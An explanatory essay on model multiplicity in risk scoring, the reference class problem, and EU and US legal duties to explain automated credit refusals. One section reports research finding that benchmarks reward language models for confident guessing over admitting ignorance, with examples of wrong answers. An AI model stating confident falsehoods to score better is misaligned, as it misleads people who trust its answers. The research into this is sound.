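Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built a dataset of 17,542 releases and used it to find 78 alternative scorecards with similar accuracy. When they tested these on the people released in 2019, two scorecards picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%.

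That is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. Two models disagree about a person, on a yes-or-no question, when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 35 people in 100, which is roughly the error rate of ordinary scorecards in this study, they could disagree about as many as 70. With 78 such models, if the errors were spread evenly, about 27 would be wrong about each person. Then 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs would disagree, and only 54% would agree. The real scorecards mostly made mistakes about the same people, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that this is partly because they also required every scorecard to treat groups similarly and to lower the risk when a prisoner makes progress.

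Other studies have found more disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examined data on American defendants from the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. An algorithm listed every small decision tree that came close to the best one in accuracy and simplicity, more than two million of them. About 52% of people got conflicting predictions from these trees. The conflict with the Catalan result is milder than it may seem, because ambiguity counts a person as soon as one model's prediction differs from the others, so it can only rise as models are added. For Catalonia, ambiguity is about 30% with just 78 models.

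A bank can find most of the conflicts with far fewer than two million models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 trees in the usual way and found conflicting predictions for 48% of people. But varying the training data is important. In an artificial dataset where half the cases were coin flips, 10,000 models trained on the same records agreed about these cases far too often, while 200 models trained on random resamples of the records revealed most of the conflict. So if a bank reports that all its models agree about an applicant, one should ask how the bank varied them.

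In medical imaging, a neural network's random starting point can change a diagnosis. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks in groups of 50. The networks in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Nearly all the networks in a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, yet the share of images on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one type of network reading blood cells to 50% for another reading breast ultrasounds. Larger networks disagreed less where they were also more accurate. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, because all 50 networks gave the same wrong answer for some images.

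*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that predictions vary most near the cut-off and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

A single output can still be explained under multiplicity. All 78 Catalan scorecards are readable, and each fully explains its own predictions. But their weights differ a lot, so two scorecards that both rate a prisoner as high-risk may do so for different reasons. Similarly, the bank can explain exactly how it got 28.9% and still be unable to tell the applicant why it did not use the scorecard that gives 18.2%. The bank has to justify its choice of scorecard, and a conflict between equally good models may even be a ground for reversing the refusal.

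Singh and Castillo propose resolving conflicts in the prisoner's favour by assigning the lowest risk that any of the 78 scorecards gives. On the test data, this wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for ordinary scorecards, but it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. Other options are to average the models, which makes the result harder to read, or to send contested cases to a human reviewer, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend.

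### One person, several risks

Even with excellent data, a bank can observe only how often groups of borrowers default, not one applicant's probability of default. An applicant who gets the loan will either default or repay. Each applicant also belongs to many groups.

Suppose 30 of 100 borrowers default. A crude model that gives each of them a 30% risk is calibrated, because 30% of them default. A second model considers whether a borrower has a permanent job. Of the 50 who do, 5 default, and of the 50 who don't, 25 default. The second model gives the first group a 10% risk and the other group a 50% risk, so it is calibrated too. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, it will refuse a borrower with a permanent job if it uses the crude model and lend to the same borrower if it uses the second.

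Accuracy can decide between these two models. A common measure is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The crude model scores 0.21 and the job model 0.17, so the job model is better. But suppose a third model uses savings instead of jobs, also splits the borrowers into 50 with a 10% default rate and 50 with a 50% rate, and so also scores 0.17. For someone with a permanent job but no savings, the job model outputs 10% and the savings model 50%, and neither calibration nor accuracy gives a reason to prefer one model over the other.

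Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, one must first assign the event to a class, and that different classes yield different probabilities. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The choice of class can also be unjust. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a woman at a club who inferred a man's role there from the race of the club's attendants. Whether he wore a uniform or dinner attire would have been a better guide.

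A class that takes everything about a person into account is too small to estimate a probability from, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. It could consider her age and blood pressure, then her weight, job, marital status and vaccinations. But each addition makes the class smaller, and long before the list is complete, Alice is the only person left in it. A model such as the scorecard gets around this by assuming a formula that covers combinations nobody has recorded. The probability then depends on the choice of formula, as it did before on the choice of class.

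*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates the metaphysical question of which class reveals an event's true probability, if every event has a single one, from the epistemic question of which class to use. The paper argues that neither is a problem if probabilities are predictions that people construct with models. This seems right about the metaphysics, and it suggests what the bank should tell the applicant. "About 29 in 100 people with your score default" describes what the bank knows, provided the scorecard is calibrated, whereas "Your risk is 28.9%" sounds like a measurement of the applicant. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a related point in the Loomis case of 2016, when it noted that a defendant's risk score came from data about groups. Still, the bank has to pick a model, and its choice matters a lot to the borrower with a job and no savings.

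### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues show that data can help settle such disputes even when the models are equally accurate. If two models disagree substantially about many people, those people form a new reference class. One can check how often its members default, and at least one of the models must have been wrong about that rate.

In the example, suppose that each of the four combinations of job and savings contains 25 borrowers. The following numbers fit everything said so far:

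| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Job model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job and savings | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Permanent job, no savings | 16% | 10% | 50% |
| Savings, no permanent job | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| Neither | 84% | 50% | 50% |

The two models disagree about the borrowers in the middle rows. Among those with a job but no savings, 16% default, so the savings model's 50% is badly off. Correcting it to 16% for this group lowers its average squared error from 0.170 to 0.141. The job model needs the same correction for borrowers with savings but no job. Now the models output 10% and 16% for both groups, and the bank would lend whichever it used. (Four defaults among 25 people could easily be luck, so in practice the groups have to be much larger.)

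With more complicated models, one repeats these steps. Every correction reduces the error of at least one model by at least a set amount, so the process has to end fairly soon, and it ends only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two parties accept the same data but have equally accurate models that disagree substantially about many people, at least one of the models can be improved.

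This is compatible with the disagreement that other researchers have measured, because they mostly looked at models of one type, such as small decision trees, and a corrected model need not be of that type. If a bank insists on a scorecard with four numbers, the scorecard may have no room for the correction, and adding corrections as exceptions gradually makes it harder to read.

The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. In the table, both models still output 10% for borrowers with a job and savings, of whom only 4% default, and 50% for those with neither, of whom 84% default. Since the models agree about these people, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the errors. No amount of data can settle some questions. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before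 time began. No record of the weather could distinguish the two. Similarly, a default rate of 29% might mean that every applicant has a 29% chance of defaulting, or that 29 in 100 are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection from the individual's point of view, using an imaginary person called Kasey. Suppose two models agree to within one percentage point about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Why should Kasey care that the models agree about everybody else? Roth and colleagues reply that few people are in Kasey's position, so an institution can give each of them extra attention, for instance from a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable. This is a good reply where the contested group is small. In the Catalan study, however, nearly a third of people got a conflicting prediction from at least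 one scorecard, and a panel of experts for all of them would be expensive.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) later named the two problems the *individual* reference class problem, which concerns one person's probability, and the reference class problem *at scale*, which arises when an institution makes predictions about many people at once. Statistical tools can't solve the individual problem, but they can greatly reduce the problem at scale.

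So uncertainty about the world does not stop the bank from explaining its 28.9% figure, but it cannot explain why this applicant would default, because nobody knows whether they would.

### Explaining an error rate and explaining an error

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which is called *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this statistically. It considers how a model that has finished *pretraining*, the stage at which it learns to predict text, handles facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn the rules of grammar from many examples, but it can't work out Alice's birthday from other people's.

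Their argument relies on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. Then one should expect that roughly 20% of further birthdays from the same kind of source would be ones the text never mentioned, because facts that appear only once indicate how many more are still missing. A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as the training text does, including for people whose birthdays it has never encountered. For these people it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. More precisely, with a probability of at least 99%,

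error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are facts appearing once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 20%, m = 364 and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 18.9%, minus δ. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

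A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. Calibration is desirable in a credit model, but in a model that produces text it means making factual claims as often as people do, whether or not the model contains the relevant facts.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, gives an example from one set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which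 made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

This is a convincing explanation of why pretrained models make many errors of a certain kind, but it does not explain any particular error. In May 2025, the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The theorem gives reason to expect wrong dates for people whose birthdays are rarely mentioned, but it would fit 16 June just as well as 15 June. Explaining why the model answered 15 June would require the scores it gave to the possible dates, the random draw if there was one, and an account of how it arrived at those scores.

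The theorem also does not explain why language models have often invented books and articles, even though real publications tend to be mentioned many times, on authors' websites and in other people's references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

A bank can make the same substitution when a refused applicant complains. It may say, correctly, that any model of default makes mistakes and that its own makes fewer than most. That explains why it wrongly refuses some people. But if one of this applicant's two missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, and the bank would have lent to someone with only one, then this refusal is explained by a mistake in the record, which the bank will find only by checking the record.

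## Reading what the law requires to be explained

The law usually entitles an applicant refused by a bank to more than an error rate, though how much more depends on the country and on how involved a person was in the decision. Whether the bank's tool counts as "statistical" matters less often. When it does, it mostly determines whether a set of rules applies at all, and lawmakers have used the label in contradictory ways.

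### Where the label makes a difference

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The main test is whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), this inference takes place mainly while people are building the system. Systems that learned from data or reason from knowledge encoded by experts pass the test, but systems that only execute rules defined solely by people do not. The scorecard therefore passes if a program fitted the 0.7 for a missed payment but fails if a loan officer picked it, even though the arithmetic is the same.

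One sentence in the guidelines could nevertheless be misread as exempting the scorecard. It exempts systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and it names linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. The exemption is for systems that speed these methods up, rather than for the methods themselves. The Commission's examples are models that accelerate weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth, and none of them involves refusing a person's application. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties defends this narrow reading, pointing out that the exemption covers adjustments to a system's computational performance and not to its decision-making model. Fitting the scorecard to past loans sets the decision-making model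 itself, so on this reading the exemption does not cover it.

The Commission's reasoning is less reassuring than its examples. It concedes that the exempt models can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. That reason could also apply to logistic regression, which banks have used for decades. The ICCL calls the reason bizarre and objects that, under the Act's preamble, learning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also exempt systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Their examples are forecasts that repeat an average, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. The scorecard does much more than this because it distinguishes between applicants.

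The fitted scorecard is probably an AI system under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. A bank that relies on that one sentence to treat its scorecard as outside the Act is taking a risk.

American bank regulators' guidance on models covers methods with a statistical basis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Using the scorecard takes only simple arithmetic, but its numbers come from statistical theory, so it probably counts as a model.

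A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore does not cover a language model that recommends refusals, even though this is the hardest tool to account for. The regulators still expect the bank to work out suitable controls for it. For the models it does cover, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It concerns the bank's own risk from bad models and gives the applicant no rights. It mentions interpretability measures only as one way to check a model when evaluating its theory is impractical.

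A lender can also gain something from the label. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, which is responsible for the regulation, separates "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring systems from all others, which it calls judgmental. To qualify, a system has to meet four conditions:

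- It rests on data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- The lender, or whoever supplied the system, developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it stops predicting well.

In return, the lender may use age as a predictive factor, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, the lender may use age only to help determine some other relevant element of creditworthiness. To call its system "statistical", a lender therefore has to meet a standard and keep meeting it. A language model that nobody has validated against repayment records would presumably fail that standard, even if it computes probabilities. Under either kind of system,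 Regulation B requires the lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons.

Colorado's 2026 law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps to make a decision about an individual. A fitted scorecard, a formula that a loan officer made up and a language model all meet this definition, whether or not they count as AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies regardless of method. Its rules on automated decisions refer only to "automated processing", so a lender can't avoid them by arguing that its formula isn't AI.

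### Two European judgments on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

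Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which creates no rights by itself, so legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the features and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied a probability.

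In December 2023 the Court rejected this argument. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's decision counted, only the lender would have to explain it, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had produced the score.

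If the applicant's bank had bought its 28.9% estimate from an agency and almost always refused people above 20%, the agency would be taking an automated decision, even though it only sells probabilities. If a loan officer really weighs the figure against an interview and the applicant's payslips, Article 22 may not apply. Cases in between are difficult because "strongly" has no exact threshold.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in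 court, pleading trade secrecy. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing further. CK challenged that decision before a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert said the agency should also disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had reason to want such a check, because the information CK received showed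 very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency has to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to arrive at the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

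The bank can do this for the applicant in a few sentences. It can say that it based the decision on the values it has on record, which are two missed payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and one year at the current address. It can add that with one missed payment the risk would have been 16.8%, below its limit of 20%. Giving the applicant only the formula would not be enough, even though the formula describes the model completely and faithfully.

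The Court derives the right from the need to contest a decision, since people cannot sensibly challenge a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. But the information its press release suggests, about how different data would have changed the result, is at least as useful for recourse as for contesting the decision. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to be told that the bank counted two missed payments, because the applicant could then see that one of them was someone else's.

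The word "actually" in the judgment also matters. The Court in effect demands a faithful explanation, one that matches the calculation and does not merely sound sensible. Such an explanation is easy to give for a scorecard and difficult for a neural network, but the judgment contains no exception for models that are hard to explain.

Under the Court's compromise on trade secrets, an agency that believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. This procedure is a good remedy for secrecy, but it doesn't make a model with millions of fitted numbers understandable, because a judge can't interpret those numbers any better than CK could.

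In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate refusals. The present wording continues to apply unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

### Newer European rights

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to *solely* automated ones, so a lender can easily avoid them by having an employee take part. The new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. If automated processing of personal data plays any part in the assessment, even when a loan officer signs off on the decision, the consumer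 can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A loan applicant can ask the bank for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank owes this explanation even if another company built the model. The article applies only where EU law does not already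 provide the same right elsewhere, so the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive will often apply to loans instead. Article 86 is likely to matter more in fields such as hiring and education, when an employee makes the final decision.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III, which contains most duties for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank might argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet, because the rule classifying systems as high-risk is itself in Chapter III. But Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, which names credit scoring, and the courts will have to decide which reading is right.

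### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

American law has a narrower, much older and more precise duty. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on refusals, requires a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, the notice has to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. "Your risk is 28.9% and our limit is 20%" would therefore break the rule, even though it is true.

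The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. The lender may not leave out any principal factor, even if the applicant will not understand what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is sufficient, without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

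A score is a sum, so someone has to decide which parts of it were the reasons for the decision. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other method with substantially similar results. The lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Under either method, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

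The two methods can disagree. Suppose the people whom the bank only just accepts average 1 missed payment, a debt-to-income ratio of 52% and 1.8 years at their address, while all applicants average 0.5 missed payments, 30% and 8 years. The table shows what each feature adds to the log-odds of default, so a positive difference counts against the applicant.

| Feature | Applicant | Just accepted | Difference | All applicants | Difference |
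|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.40 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.35 | +1.05 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.80 | 2.08 | −0.28 | 1.20 | +0.60 |
| Years at address | −0.10 | −0.18 | +0.08 | −0.80 | +0.70 |

Missed payments rank first among the reasons under either comparison. The debt ratio counts against the applicant when the comparison is with all applicants, but in the applicant's favor when it is with those who barely passed. Both notices would be lawful, and each would be true relative to its comparison group.

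The applicant can't learn from either one what to do to get the loan. Cutting the debt ratio from 45% to 32% would lower the risk to 19.5%, and the bank would lend, but the notice based on applicants who barely passed would not mention debt. It might mention length of residence, which would take about five years to have the same effect. Regulators wrote Regulation B to expose discrimination and inform applicants about a decision already made, and helping them get a different decision is at best a by-product.

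The CFPB also publishes a sample letter for credit refusals based on a score. The letter states that the points come from analyses of many customers' repayment histories, then lists the reasons applicants "did not score well compared with other applicants", such as insufficient credit experience. The regulator plainly thought that using a statistical method was compatible with giving specific reasons.

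A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. A lender cannot simply copy these factors into its refusal notice, because they explain the score and not the refusal. Explaining the 28.9% likewise differs from explaining the bank's decision.

The refusal notice has become more important since another protection was removed. Regulation B long allowed applicants to challenge a neutral factor because of its effect on, say, one ethnic group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April with effect from July, removes this kind of liability on the ground that the 1974 law never authorised it. The rule also changes the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special lending programmes, but it leaves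 the duty to give reasons unchanged. However, a notice listing the reasons for one refusal reveals little about a pattern across thousands of applicants.

The Colorado General Assembly passed its law in May 2026 to replace an AI law from 2024. From 1 January 2027, organisations must notify people when they are dealing with technology that materially influences decisions about loans, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care or public services. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the technology's role in plain language. People can then ask for the personal data it used, have factual errors corrected and request a meaningful human review. The state's attorney general is due to issue detailed rules on these descriptions by 1 January 2027.

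Describing a tool's role may explain much less than giving a reason. "A scoring model assessed your application and its result led to the refusal" arguably describes the role but would be useless as a reason under Regulation B. The right to correct data and obtain a review is worth more to the applicant with somebody else's missed payment on file. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must give organisations 60 days to fix a violation where possible. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

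| Rule | Which decisions it covers | What the organisation has to explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | On request, normally within a month |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve any automated processing of personal data | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | On request |
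| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request |
| Regulation B | Credit refusals by any method | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on later request |
| Colorado's law | Important ones that technology materially influences | The technology's role | Within 30 days of an adverse decision, from 2027 |

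### Whether computed explanations satisfy these duties

The bank can meet all of these duties with a scorecard. With a neural network it would need post-hoc explanations, and legal scholars doubt that these are good enough. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of seventeen properties to assess what several fields of mostly European law would demand of an explanation. Twelve describe the explanation itself, such as its correctness, its size and whether identical inputs always get identical explanations. The other five concern the process around it, such as whether people can object to it and whether somebody keeps a record.

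Fresz and colleagues found that different laws require different explanations. A refused loan applicant needs an account of a single decision, while somebody who has to show that a product is safe needs an account of the whole model. In a less familiar case, a company director who relies on a model's recommendation may have to pay for the company's resulting losses unless they took proper care. Some lawyers consider a black box acceptable here if the company monitors it well and its results are correct, while others think that a director who cannot explain a recommendation has no proper basis for following it. Fresz and colleagues describe the director's task as a plausibility check, much like the one German courts expect of directors who follow an expert's advice. A bank's managers may therefore need explanations to protect themselves, regardless of what they owe applicants.

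Current methods fall short mainly on correctness, which this report calls faithfulness. The most common attribution techniques do not guarantee that their results describe the model, and they rarely indicate how reliable those results are. Using several methods helps to spot errors, but there is no established way to choose between them when they disagree. This analysis predates the Court of Justice's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet, which makes the problem more pressing. If the law requires an explanation of the principles that the agency actually applied, an attribution that may be incorrect is a weak answer.

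Regulation B has a related gap. Both methods the CFPB accepts start from the applicant's score on each factor. A scorecard provides these scores because it adds up one contribution per feature. A neural network combines its features in ways that do not split into separate contributions, so the lender must first choose a method for assigning them. It is then hard to establish whether the result is "substantially similar" to that of an accepted method, because neither accepted method applies directly to the network.

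Courts have only begun to work out how the right to an explanation applies. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos examine cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU about which decisions the GDPR's right covers, what an explanation has to contain and how to balance it against other people's interests. They argue that Article 86 of the AI Act, like the GDPR, leaves many legal questions open, and that the GDPR cases can help in interpreting it.

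Górski makes the more basic objection that if consumers need a justification, even a faithful account of the model does not give them one. The laws partly meet that need. The AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and Regulation B requires the reasons for the refusal, not merely for the score. But none of these provisions expressly requires the bank to defend its 20% limit, or to mention that an equally accurate scorecard would have put the applicant at 18.2%.

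### Complexity and probability as defences

In a circular of May 2022, the CFPB, an American regulator, warned lenders that they could not justify breaking the rules on refusal notices by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with lenders who pick reasons from the official sample forms even when the real reasons are not on them. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

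Complexity is still not a defence after the withdrawal. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, which still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored and makes no exception for lenders who do not know what those factors were. But lenders may expect less trouble from the regulator now that it no longer publicly commits itself to this reading.

Italy's highest administrative court rejected the same excuse in 2019, in a case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The court accepted that building such an algorithm takes technical and statistical skills as well as legal ones. But it held that the authority had to explain the technical formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges could understand it.

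Attempts to keep a tool's workings secret have had more success. Eric Loomis, whose case was discussed earlier, received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this made it impossible to check the score, and that a score based on groups violated his right to an individual sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the sentencing judge had also relied on other grounds.

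The court did require that a score not determine the sentence and that judges receive written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. In this case it was the defendant who argued that the score was only a probability about a group. The court agreed and gave this as a reason to limit what judges may do with the score.

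Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district rated them with a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and it used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. A software company owned the model and kept its calculations secret, even from the district. The district admitted that it could not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's rating, because it would have to repeat the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the teachers' claim could go to trial, since they had no meaningful way to make sure their ratings were right. The company could keep its secret, but the district might then have to stop using the ratings for dismissals. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings that the teachers could not verify.

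The two American cases are reasonably consistent. The Wisconsin defendant could check the inputs to a score that was one consideration among several, whereas the Houston teachers could lose their jobs because of a rating about which they could check almost nothing. The applicant is closer to the teachers' position if the bank refuses everyone above 20% without looking further, although the constitutional right the teachers relied on binds public bodies, not private banks.

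The Houston teachers also argued that the model was too imprecise to be a rational basis for dismissals, but the judge disagreed because the Constitution lets public bodies use fairly crude tools. A public employer can therefore defend its use of an imprecise statistical model and still owe the people it rates a way to check their results.

No court in these cases accepted a system's complexity, or the fact that its output was only a probability, as sufficient reason to withhold an explanation. SCHUFA came closest to testing the argument about probability, and lost. Organisations have instead avoided explaining their models by pleading trade secrecy, as in Wisconsin, by disputing that a rule covers their system, or by having a person make the final decision. If a bank has an employee make the final decision, that employee can be asked to explain it.

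## Deciding whether tested accuracy can stand in for an explanation

A bank cannot satisfy any of these laws by telling a refused applicant how accurate its model is. But several philosophers think accuracy should be enough, at least in medicine. They argue that if tests show a tool is right more often than doctors, delaying its use until someone can explain it will harm patients. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) surveys this debate and argues that accuracy is not enough.

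### Arguments that accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments that did have an explanation turned out to be mistakes. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. The argument goes roughly like this:

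1. A correct diagnosis or an effective treatment benefits patients whether or not anyone can explain it.
2. Where medical theory is incomplete, a careful test is better evidence that something works than an explanation is.
3. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain therefore harms patients, and they get nothing that makes up for it.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". The first two steps are hard to deny, so critics dispute the third, which assumes that a tool has to be less accurate to be easier to explain. Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off. The third step also assumes that explanations do nothing for patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the preference for accurate black boxes may be the lethal prejudice, because what patients gain from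 a tool depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output.

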